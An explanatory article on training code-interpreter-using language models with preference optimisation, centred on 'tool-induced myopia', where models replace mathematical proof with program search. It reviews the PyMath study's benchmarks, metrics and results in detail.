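# Preference optimisation for teaching language models to reason with code tools

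## Background: models that run code and training on preferred answers

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. The trainer collects two answers to the same question, marks one as better, and adjusts the model to make answers like the better one more likely. Researchers first designed these methods mainly for chatbots. From 2024 they also applied them to models that solve mathematical problems with a code interpreter, a sandbox that runs the model's code and returns the output. Such a tool-augmented model can use code for the parts of a problem that a computer does well, and it often gets more answers right than the same model without the interpreter (the no-tool model). A right answer can still come with a poor argument, though, and improving the argument may be harder than getting more answers right.

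### The interpreter loop

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) uses a competition problem as an example. The task is to find every run of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the product of one pair equals the sum of the products of the other two.

Call the smallest number n. Six numbers split into three pairs in 15 ways, and in each split any of the three products could be the one that stands alone, which makes 45 equations for every n. A tool-augmented model might start with a sentence or two to this effect and then write a short program:

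```python
from itertools import permutations

hits = []
for n in range(1, 1001):
    for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n + 6)):
        if a*b + c*d == e*f:
            hits.append(n)
            break
print(hits)
```

Here the model stops generating. The interpreter runs the program and returns the text `[1, 2, 6]`, and the surrounding software appends that text to everything the model has written so far. The model then continues from the longer text. It might write that three sets work for n up to 1,000 and that larger n still needs an argument. Whichever pair stands alone, its product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The other two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), the smallest total that any four of the numbers can give. So the equation requires

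2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20,

which rearranges to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, and n cannot exceed 6. The program has already covered every n from 1 to 6. The answer is therefore {1, …, 6}, {2, …, 7} and {6, …, 11}, and the solution is complete.

*ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) presents this loop as an algorithm. In round i, the model generates a piece of reasoning, rᵢ. If rᵢ contains a final answer in a marked box, the loop ends. Otherwise the model writes a program, aᵢ, the interpreter returns an output, oᵢ, and the software adds all three to the record. The whole attempt, r₁a₁o₁r₂a₂o₂ … rₙ, is called a trajectory. The interpreter returns error messages the same way as results, so the model can repair a program that crashed. Some sandboxes also keep their memory between calls. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), variables and imports persist, so the model can extend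 an earlier computation without starting again.

The model writes only part of a trajectory, because the interpreter produces the outputs. A training method has to account for this.

### What code adds, and what it leaves to the model

Code gives a model exact arithmetic, fast enumeration (as with the thousand values of n above) and symbolic algebra, in which a library solves or simplifies an equation without rounding. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured the value of the arithmetic in *PAL*. They replaced one number in each question of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a random integer of up to seven digits. When Codex, an OpenAI model for code, reasoned in text, it solved 65.6% of the original problems and 23.1% of the altered ones. When it wrote programs and left the calculation to Python, it solved 72.0% of the original problems and 61.2% of the altered ones. Large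 numbers might also have affected how the model read the question, so Gao and colleagues compared its written reasoning on the two versions of 25 problems. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, which suggests that arithmetic was the main difficulty.

The model still has to plan the solution. Gou and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of ToRA without the written reasoning between programs, and its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell from 44.6% to 36.8%. The loss was 16.3 points in precalculus and under one point in counting and probability. Gao and colleagues, however, found that adding sentences alongside the code brought no further benefit on grade-school problems, and kept only meaningful variable names. Although the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, a plausible explanation is that variable names can express the plan for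 an easy word problem but often not for a harder one.

### How developers train and grade such models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example solutions. For ToRA, Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 solve training problems with an interpreter, discarded trajectories with wrong answers or tool errors, and fine-tuned smaller models on the remaining 16,000. Their training loss covers the reasoning and the programs but not the interpreter's outputs. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same choice as a mask, which is 1 for each token (word fragment) of text or code that the model should learn to write and 0 for everything else. Without the mask, the model would also learn to predict what programs print, which the interpreter already computes.

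Imitation is limited because the examples show only good solutions. Gou and colleagues worried that training on one valid trajectory per problem would leave a model inflexible, so they sampled 64 new attempts at each training problem. They kept the valid attempts and had a teacher model finish failed ones from partway through. This added variety, but failed attempts entered the training data only after the teacher had repaired them.

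Preference pairs let a model learn from failed solutions as well as successful ones. Each pair consists of two solutions to the same problem, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and the model learns from the difference between them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the main method in the later experiments, raises the probability of chosen solutions over rejected ones, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Whoever builds the pairs decides what counts as better, and that decision largely determines what the model can learn. They could prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, a solution with fewer tool calls, or a full derivation over a shortcut to the same answer.

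Reinforcement learning does not need prepared solutions. The model makes its own attempts and receives a numerical reward for each. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues follow a framework called ReTool, in which the reward is +1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 if it does not. The algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely.

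The reward in that calculation depends only on the final answer. On the six-integers problem, a trajectory that stopped at the printed list would earn the same reward as the one that went on to prove n ≤ 6. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this weakness in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* and call solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning "false positives".

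Researchers mostly use other models to grade the reasoning itself. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution for correctness. People can label steps one by one to create its training data, but this is expensive. Xiong and colleagues describe a cheaper method, in which a model completes the solution many times from a given step and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. A step can therefore score well because it leads to right answers, even if it doesn't follow from the step before. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that reads one or two solutions alongside written grading instructions and returns scores or a verdict. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use both, with GPT-5 as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter PRM whose developers trained it on about 800,000 annotated steps.

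### From prompting to built-in interpreters

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) names PAL and a similar method, Program of Thoughts, as the starting points of program-aided reasoning. Both date from 2022 and work by prompting alone. In PAL, the prompt contains a few worked examples in code, and the model imitates their form on a new question. The interpreter then runs the finished program once, and its output is the answer. Gao and colleagues noted that the code could run piece by piece, with the results fed back to the model, but they used a single run for simplicity.

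In 2023, ToRA made feedback from the code interpreter central to its method and trained models to use it. Its 34-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 42.5% for GPT-4 reasoning in text and 51.8% for GPT-4 writing programs. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues moved from training by imitation to training on preferences. Existing methods of direct preference learning assumed a single chat reply, so the team derived a version for whole trajectories, with interpreter outputs between the model's steps.

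In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, commercial reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning both to use tools and to reason about when to use them (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's system card, the models call tools such as Python within their chains of thought, the working they produce before a reply. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition exam. OpenAI said that access to a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier and cautioned against comparing this score with those of models without tools.

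By late 2026, code execution is a standard feature. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, which covers GPT-6 Astra, describes models that write Python in an isolated virtual machine and keep rewriting a failed program until it runs. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude runs Python and Bash, and Google's Gemini interface also includes code execution, as Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* entry notes. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a review of two of Anthropic's 2026 models, reports that Python tools also improve results outside mathematics, on PDF documents and on a benchmark called BenchCAD.

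In some systems, the model also no longer has to wait for each tool result and read it before continuing. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide describes a mode in which the model continues reasoning while an application runs a tool. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls other tools, including the code interpreter, and processes their results before returning anything. Anthropic documents a similar arrangement for Claude. Much of the intermediate output may then never reach the model. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* guide recommends ordinary direct calls when the model must judge each result afresh, and a mathematical argument that develops as results come in seems to be such a case.

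How often a model runs code is a poor predictor of its accuracy. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* compares two open-weight models that both score 99.2% on the 2025 AIME when given an interpreter. GPT-OSS-120B called the interpreter on 99.7% of problems, and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%.

The main experiments on preference training used Google's Gemma at 7 and 9 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, all much weaker than today's best models. After training, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model of Xiong and colleagues solved 54.5% of MATH. In the study by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with an interpreter solved 27.0% of the competition problems before any preference training. When GPT-6 Astra launched, The Next Web (2026) reported that it scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a far harder benchmark. The older scores are useful for measuring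 how much a method changes one model's performance, but they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Outside researchers cannot simply repeat the experiments on the newest models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

### Evidence or replacement

Suppose a model runs the six-integers program, reads `[1, 2, 6]` and declares the list complete. Its answer is correct and its code ran without error, but it has shown nothing about n = 1,001. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia, meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. Another model could take the same output, add the three-line bound and have a proof. A reward for the final answer treats the two solutions alike, but someone building a preference pair can mark the proof as chosen and the bare search as rejected. It is much less clear whether training on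 many such pairs would teach a model to prove things, using code as evidence within an argument rather than as a replacement for it, or only to produce text that looks like a proof.

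## How running code can replace reasoning

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the term tool-induced myopia only when the model has called the code interpreter correctly and the code has run without error and returned valid output. The term therefore excludes solutions ruined by a crashed program or a misused function. It covers cases where the tool worked properly but the reasoning around it is still less thorough than the problem requires. The team studied the code interpreter alone partly to avoid the faults that search engines and other outside services introduce.

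The narrowing takes several forms. A model may enumerate cases where the problem calls for a proof, or skip a derivation it needs. It may treat a check of finitely many cases as proof for all cases, or stop as soon as the code returns a plausible answer. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues do not count running code as myopia in itself. For example, a model may explain why the determinant of some matrix settles the question and then evaluate it in Python. They class myopia as a kind of hallucination, which stretches the usual meaning of the word because every statement in a myopic solution can be true.

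### A search without a bound

The six-integers problem comes from the 2017 Junior Balkan Mathematical Olympiad, and the myopic solution to it that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues print is by Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model. It starts well. Gemini calls the smallest number n and supposes that the product standing alone is the largest one available, (n + 4)(n + 5). The other four numbers can pair up in three ways, and each way gives an equation:

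- n(n + 1) + (n + 2)(n + 3) = (n + 4)(n + 5), which simplifies to n² − 3n = 14
- n(n + 2) + (n + 1)(n + 3) = (n + 4)(n + 5), which simplifies to n² − 3n = 17
- n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = (n + 4)(n + 5), which simplifies to n² − 3n = 18

Only the equation with 18 has a positive whole-number solution, n = 6. That deals with 3 of the 45 possible equations. For the other 42, Gemini uses a Python script, which tries all 15 pairings for each n up to some limit and reports solutions at n = 1, 2 and 6. Gemini then writes that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gives the three sets as its final answer.

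The answer is right, and the script checked every pairing for every n in its range, but nothing in the solution rules out a larger n. Gemini had already written down almost everything it needed to rule one out. Its third equation sets the smallest possible sum of two products equal to the largest possible value of the remaining one. Gemini only solved this as an equation, but treating it as an inequality gives the bound n ≤ 6 that completes the proof. Art of Problem Solving's *2017 JBMO Problems/Problem 1*, a wiki page with worked solutions, uses it this way.

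A derivation can also explain why solutions are so rare, which the script's output does not. Three of the six numbers are even. If two even numbers shared a product, exactly one of the three products would be odd, and the equation could not balance. Two of the numbers are multiples of 3. If they were in different products, exactly one product would not be divisible by 3, and again the equation could not balance. These two facts leave only 2 of the 15 pairings for any n.

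In another of the printed cases, a "lame king" moves like a chess king but never to a cell in its own column. It starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 board, and the problem asks how many cells it can visit without repeating one. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answers 43, but its attempt at an upper bound shows only that a complete tour needs at least 7 moves, which is not an upper bound. It then asserts that a sharper count gives 42 moves, and mentions a computer search as one way to find a suitable path. A short argument proves the bound. Every move changes the column by one, so the king alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered columns. The even-numbered columns contain 21 cells, so the king can visit at most 22 cells in the odd-numbered columns, for a total of 43. o4-mini's solution again includes the key fact, noting early on that each move changes the column by one.

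In Claude Opus 4's case, the pattern rests on only three values. Here a set of points is overdetermined if they lie on the graph of a nonzero polynomial whose degree is at least two less than the number of points. The task is to find how many overdetermined subsets a set of n points can have if the set itself is not overdetermined. After several rounds of debugging, Claude's code produces values that match 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n for n = 2, 3 and 4, and Claude sets out to verify the pattern further. The formula is correct, but the three values, 0, 1 and 4, also fit (n − 2)², which gives 9 at n = 5 instead of the correct 11.

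That solution also contains a mistake. For n = 3, Claude counts the points (0, 0) and (2, 0) as an overdetermined pair because both lie on a constant polynomial, but that polynomial is zero, which the definition excludes. Code can run without error and still test the wrong condition, so this example casts some doubt on the assumption that the tool's output is valid.

### A habit older than the interpreter

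Models also generalise from a few cases when they have no code to run. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) recruited evaluators who were former olympiad medallists or had doctoral training to read models' solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The fallacies they catalogued included "proof by example" and "solution by trial-and-error". DeepSeek's model gave the right final answer on 63.2% of the problems that had one, but none of those answers came with a fully correct solution. No model gave fully correct solutions for more than 14.3% of its right answers.

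Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured more directly how often models generalise from numerical examples. They turned olympiad-level inequalities into questions with checkable answers, such as finding the best constant. They asked 29 models for rigorous steps, gave them no code tool, and used separate judge models to look for particular flaws. On average, 59.7% of a model's solutions drew a general conclusion from specific numerical examples. The rate varied a good deal between models. It was 38.0% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 84.0% for GPT-4.1, the model that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues later trained. GPT-4.1 reached the right answer on 40.5% of the problems, and did so with sound steps on 2.5%.

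So the interpreter cannot be the only cause. It may still make the habit worse, because checking a thousand cases with it takes no more effort than checking three and looks far more convincing. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues can call the myopia tool-induced only if they compare each model with the same model without the tool, which they do in most of their measurements.

Scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what today's models can prove. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, where every problem requires a proof, and the best earned about 30% of the marks. On the 2026 olympiad, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, according to Enterprise DNA, a data-training company. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and right reasoning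 is smaller for the best and largest models, whereas earlier work had found that it grew with model size. However, in *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tested GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro among others, models did almost perfectly on university problems that have a standard method but often failed on the exact logical steps that full rigour requires. Even so, a strong model that leaves out a bound as easy as n ≤ 6 could probably have written it.

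### Problems that code can help with but not finish

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PyMath, a collection of problems that models are likely to try to solve by computing but that computing alone will not solve. They drew the problems from four existing sources of competition problems. They used only the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, to limit the chance that models had seen the answers in training. They also took only problems rated 5 or higher from Omni-Math, a collection of olympiad problems rated for difficulty from 1 to 10.

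GPT-5 then judged whether Python would be useful for solving each problem and whether Python alone would be enough. The prompt listed factors to consider, including the area of mathematics, the kind of answer required and the insights that a program could not supply. The team kept the problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not enough on its own.

| Source | Considered | Kept | In the evaluation set |
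|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 2024–2025 | 60 | 13 | 3 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 171 | 89 |
| OlympicArena | 169 | 47 | 6 |
| Omni-Math | 2,569 | 1,448 | 902 |
| Total | 3,472 | 1,679 | 1,000 |

Omni-Math supplies nine out of ten evaluation problems in PyMath, so results on PyMath largely reflect performance on Omni-Math. *TIM*, the code release from Megagon Labs, where the three authors work, also contains a separate validation set of 82 problems. That leaves just under 600 for preference training.

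The labels depend on GPT-5's judgement, which the team checked on 40 random questions. Two of the authors labelled the questions independently and agreed with each other on 37 of the 40 for usefulness and 37 for sufficiency. Much of the agreement on sufficiency could be due to chance, since Cohen's κ, a statistic that discounts chance agreement, was 0.531. This implies that the two would have agreed on about 84% of the questions by chance.

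Both annotators confirmed 76.2% of the questions that GPT-5 had labelled useful but not sufficient. This must mean 16 of 21, since there were only 40 questions in all. A sample that small is compatible with a true figure from about 55% to 89%. If 76.2% held across PyMath, around 400 of its 1,679 problems would lack confirmation from both annotators. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues concede that the filter is imperfect and suggest that this hides some of the effect they are looking for, since a model has little chance to be myopic on a problem where code is useless. The filter could also wrongly include problems that Python is sufficient to solve, and a model that relies on code for those has done nothing wrong.

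### Reading the solutions by hand

To check whether their automatic measures detected real myopia, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read a sample of solutions by hand. They started with tool-augmented solutions that reached the correct final answer, but that the judge model rated below the no-tool version's solution and the process reward model flagged as containing an error. From these, they took each model's ten solutions with the highest miss rate (the share of steps in a reference solution that the model leaves out), which gave 70 solutions across seven models. Two authors independently checked each solution for myopia and settled disagreements by discussion. They found it in 38 of the 70 (54.3%).

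The audit found myopia in about half of the solutions it examined, but the rate among ordinary tool-augmented solutions is presumably much lower, though the audit gives no way to estimate it. The 70 audited solutions were the most extreme of those that had failed two automatic tests. Ranking them by miss rate also favoured solutions with skipped derivations, which were one of the things the annotators were looking for. In addition, PyMath consists of problems chosen to bring the behaviour out.

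Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take the result as support for their measures, but the support is modest. The annotators found no myopia in 32 of the most suspicious solutions, and they did not read a comparison group of unflagged solutions, so the result does not show how much a flag raises the odds of myopia. Myopia was more common in the samples from Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini than in those from the Gemini models, but ten hand-picked solutions per model are too few for a firm ranking. The researchers call for a larger audit with more annotators.

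The annotators also collected phrases that came just before a myopic step or signalled one. The largest group has 17 wordings about numerical checking, such as "one checks numerically". Another 13 announce verification by program ("let's double-check with code"), and 12 appeal to convergence or an apparent pattern ("results seem to be converging"). Only 4 describe a systematic search, such as an exhaustive check up to some value. These numbers count different wordings, so they do not measure how often models used each kind.

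A detector that searched for these phrases could flag sound solutions and miss flawed ones. A careful solver might well use the same phrases when double-checking a finished proof with code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did not report how often the phrases appear in sound solutions, and they describe them as indicative only. Stronger models may give no verbal sign. GPT-5 tended to substitute the code's result for the derivation and continue without comment. Such a detector would therefore work best on weaker models.

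### Is a correct answer enough?

In all these cases the code and the answer were both correct, so for many tasks no harm was done. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and contestants submit no working. Someone who needs the value of an integral for a design rarely wants the derivation. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that extending a pattern from small cases may work when a problem needs only a number. On such a task, a model that runs a search and reports the result has used its tool sensibly, and the label "myopia" seems unfair.

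The objection is weaker when nobody knows the answer in advance. Every solution in the audit had already matched an answer key. Users outside a benchmark have no key, so they need another reason to believe that a list such as `[1, 2, 6]` is complete. A pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41². Because the audit left out wrong answers, it cannot show how often the same habit produces them.

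Other tasks require the justification itself. "Determine all the sets" calls for a list and a proof that the list is complete. Scientific American describes a test called First Proof, in which mathematicians supply problems and paid experts grade the arguments in AI models' solutions. *MathArena* (2025), a project that evaluates models on recent competitions, uses grading instructions whose list of common faults begins with overgeneralisation, which means proving particular cases and then declaring the general result. Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs* makes the more practical point that a system unable to explain its decisions is harder to trust and debug. But even a polished derivation helps with debugging only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

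A search can sometimes be a proof, as in the six-integers problem once n is known to be at most 6. One example is enough to prove that something exists, so a program that printed a valid 43-cell path for the lame king would prove that 43 is achievable, and anyone could check the path by hand. o4-mini's solution can't be checked this way because it replaces most of the path with dots. The board is finite, so a search could also prove the upper bound, provided the program covered every possible path and the solution included an argument that none was missed, which any proof by exhaustive search needs.

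"Enumeration in place of proof" is therefore a fair description of myopia only when there is no reason why checking a finite set of cases is enough. PyMath's filter should remove problems that a finite search alone can settle, but some of the 5 in 21 that the annotators did not both confirm may be of this kind, and a grader who marks down the search on those problems is penalising a complete solution.

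## Measuring reasoning alongside accuracy

Two people can closely read 70 solutions, but not the 14,000 that seven models produce when each attempts 1,000 problems with and without the interpreter. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues therefore rely on four automatic measures for most of their results: final-answer accuracy, win rate, miss rate and PRM accuracy. They calculate the last three only on problems that the model answered correctly, so that a worse score points to a worse argument rather than a wrong answer. GPT-5 is the judge for every measure except PRM accuracy.

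### What each measure calculates

Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's answer matches the reference answer. If 270 of the answers to PyMath's 1,000 evaluation problems match, accuracy is 27.0%. This measures whether the tool helps a model get the answer, but not how well the model justifies it.

For the win rate, the judge compares two solutions to the same problem by the same model, one written with the tool and one without. It scores each solution's errors from 0 to 5 in four categories: logic, assumptions, creativity (here, choosing a wrong or unoriginal strategy) and algebra or arithmetic. The solution with the lower average wins, and ties go to the one with clearer reasoning. If the no-tool solutions win 60 of 100 comparisons, their win rate is 60% and that of the tool-augmented solutions is 40%.

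Because both solutions address the same problem, the win rate is the most direct measure of what access to the tool changes. Its weakness is that it relies on scores averaged across categories. A bare search that scores 2 for logic, 1 for assumptions and 0 for the rest averages 0.75. A full derivation with one serious algebra error might score 4 for algebra and 0 for the rest, which averages 1.0, so the search would win with the lower score. The scoring instructions also have no category for missing steps, so the judge has to count an absent proof as a fault of logic or assumption. By contrast, the grading prompt in *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for models that check solutions, lists missing steps as an error.

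The miss rate is the fraction of steps in a reference solution that are missing from the model's solution. To measure it, the judge splits the reference solution into its smallest self-contained steps and looks for each one in the model's solution, accepting reworded or equivalent justifications. The miss rate can detect a skipped derivation even when every statement in the model's solution is true, but it can also penalise a valid proof that uses a different approach.

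For example, suppose the reference solution to the six-integers problem has five steps: the even numbers go into separate pairs, the multiples of 3 form a pair, only two pairings remain, the resulting equations give n = 1, 2 and 6, and the three sets follow. A solution that proves n ≤ 6 and then checks the six cases by program is complete, but it contains only the last two steps, so its miss rate is 60%. A search without the bound contains the same two steps, so its miss rate is also 60%.

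PRM accuracy is in effect the percentage of solutions that the PRM passes, and it needs no reference. The researchers combine the PRM's scores for the individual steps into one verdict on the solution. They describe this only as aggregation, but the verdict can depend on the rule used. If a solution's four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.31 and 0.97, the average is 0.80, which looks like a pass, but the lowest score is 0.31, which looks like a failure. PRM accuracy can detect a false statement in the middle of a solution that ends correctly, but it is much less suited to finding a gap. In a bare search, the solution consists of a plan to test each n up to 1,000, a correct report of the program's output and a list of the right sets. A PRM could pass all of those steps even though the proof is missing, a limitation that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge.

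### Seven models with and without the interpreter

In the table, arrows run from the no-tool version to the tool-augmented version, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Win rate with tool | Miss rate | PRM accuracy | Problems on which it ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 25.9 |
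| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 99.8 |
| Mean | 37.8 → 43.3 | 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.3 |

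(Fatahi Bayat and colleagues print 37.6 and 45.9 for the no-tool means of accuracy and miss rate, but their seven rows average 37.8 and 46.2.)

On average, the tool raises accuracy by 5.5 points but worsens all three measures of reasoning. The changes in reasoning are fairly small. If the reference solution has ten steps, a correct solution omits about 4.9 of them on average with the tool and 4.6 without it. Even without the tool, the omission rate is 46.2%, which presumably reflects terse writing and alternative methods as well as real gaps.

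According to the abstract, no-tool models win "up to 41.5% more often". This figure is for GPT-4.1-mini, which has the widest gap in favour of the no-tool version. It comes from dividing the no-tool win rate of 58.6% by the tool win rate of 41.4%, which gives 1.415. The gap is 17.2 percentage points. Megagon Labs writes that no-tool models outperform "by up to 41.5%", which is easy to misread as a difference in points. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4 wins 41.9% more often with the tool than without it.

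The judge preferred the tool-augmented version for two models, Claude and o4-mini, though o4-mini's 50.9% is practically a tie. If a comparison counts only when both versions are right, o4-mini had at most 451 comparisons, and the sampling error on that many is nearly 5 points either way. GPT-4.1 had at most 246, with an error of about 6 points, so its result could also be chance, as could Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The gaps for GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and Claude look too large to be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline.

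Fatahi Bayat and colleagues argue that myopia can be recognised by steady or rising accuracy, a falling win rate and PRM accuracy, and a rising miss rate. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this pattern, as does GPT-4.1-mini if a loss of 1.3 points counts as steady accuracy. Claude and o4-mini do not fit because of their win rates, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does not fit because its PRM accuracy rose by 3.5 points.

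The exceptions matter because o4-mini and Claude account for most of the accuracy gain. They improved by 19.3 and 12.5 points, while the other five models improved by an average of 1.3 points. Neither did worse in the judge's comparison, but both did worse on the other two measures. Claude, which used code the most, fell 20.1 points in PRM accuracy, about half of the net fall across all seven models, so its PRM result directly contradicts the judge's.

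### Which problems, and how much code

Restricting the measures to correct answers can mean comparing a model with and without the tool on different problems. o4-mini solved 451 problems without the tool and 644 with it, so it solved at least 193 problems only with the tool, and these are probably harder. The miss-rate command in Megagon Labs' code release processes one version's correct solutions at a time, which suggests that the two versions' miss rates cover different sets of problems.

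This could explain o4-mini's whole increase. Suppose the tool-augmented version also solved all 451 of the earlier problems and again left out 45.5% of the reference steps on them. A miss rate of 52.5% on the 193 additional problems would then produce the reported overall rate of 47.6%. The same explanation can't account for GPT-5's whole increase, because GPT-5 solved only 44 more problems with the tool. Even if it had left out every reference step on those 44, its miss rate would have reached only 42.5%, and the actual rate was 43.8%. GPT-5 is therefore better evidence of a real change than o4-mini. Reporting every measure on the problems that both versions solved would remove most of the doubt.

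Fatahi Bayat and colleagues let each model decide when to run code, and the last column of the table shows how often each one did. The four "thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply, ran code on 68.6% of problems on average, compared with 18.9% for the other three. The researchers infer that thinking models are at higher risk of myopia. But GPT-4.1-mini ran code on only 16.4% of problems and still had the widest gap in favour of the no-tool version.

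Code that the model ran is unlikely to account for all of that gap. Even if the no-tool version had won every comparison in which the other version used code, and the remaining comparisons had split evenly, its win rate would be 16.4 + 41.8 = 58.2%, just short of the reported 58.6%. This maximum would be higher if GPT-4.1-mini used code more often on the problems it solved, which it might have. Otherwise, part of the difference comes from solutions in which the model ran no code. Having a tool available might change how a model writes, for example by making its solutions shorter. That would be an effect of tool access, but not tool-induced myopia as the researchers define it, because the model never called the tool.

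### More calls and different errors

To see whether reasoning worsens as models rely more on code, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the problems by the number of tool calls in the solution: 0 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. For most models, as the number of calls increased, the no-tool version won more often, the miss rate generally rose, and PRM accuracy typically fell. Some of these trends reversed in the group with 12 or more calls, which contains few solutions. Because the lowest group includes solutions with no calls, the results don't show the effect of the first few calls.

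The researchers also asked GPT-5 which kinds of error each solution contained, using only problems that both versions had solved. With the tool, logic errors became more common in all seven models, by 3.1 percentage points on average. Assumption errors became more common in six, by 3.4 points on average. Algebra and arithmetic errors fell by 2.4 points on average, largely because they fell by 10.3 points for Claude, but they rose slightly for three models.

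One would expect roughly this result if models hand their calculations to Python and then draw conclusions that the output does not justify. In Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' own figures, creativity errors increased for four models and decreased for three, and the average fell by 1.3 points, although they write that these errors increased "in nearly all cases". The share of solutions with no errors fell by 2.1 points.

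Longer or more complex programs do not seem to cause the misses. The researchers correlated the miss rate with the average number of lines in a block of code and with cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.22 for length and from −0.03 to 0.26 for complexity, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level. This is consistent with the account of myopia, since a short loop can replace a proof as easily as a long one. But it is only weak evidence that complexity has no effect, because a correlation of 0.26 would be significant with about 60 solutions, so at least one of the tests must have used fewer.

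### Do harder problems explain the trend?

A hard problem could make a model both call the tool more often and reason less well. More calls would then correlate with worse reasoning even if running code did not harm the model's reasoning.

The number of calls partly reflects how hard a problem is for a particular model. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model often needed only one call at one high difficulty setting, while a 4-billion-parameter model needed further rounds of running and revising code to solve the same task reliably. But models also call tools for other reasons. The case studies in *AdaTIR* (2026) include models that sent trivial arithmetic to the tool after working out the logic, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a large Qwen model that ran Python to confirm its own reasoning. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found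 that stronger models check intermediate results and revise failed attempts more often when they reason with code. The number of calls therefore includes both searches used in place of reasoning and checks on reasoning.

The trends in miss rate and PRM accuracy are quite vulnerable to this issue, because harder problems probably need longer solutions, with more steps to leave out or get wrong. The win rate is less vulnerable, since both versions attempt the same problem. But when the tool-augmented version needed a dozen calls and the no-tool version still found the right answer, the no-tool version may well have used an unusually good approach. Selecting problems with correct answers would then favour the no-tool version.

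PyMath's Omni-Math problems carry difficulty ratings, so a simple check would be to compare solutions with few and many calls at the same rating. A better test would run a model repeatedly on the same problem with randomly chosen limits on the number of calls. If solutions with a higher limit had weaker arguments, difficulty could not be the reason. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues argue that myopia recedes when the tool is removed and strengthens when reliance on it increases. They removed the tool themselves, but they only observed the increase in reliance and did not cause it.

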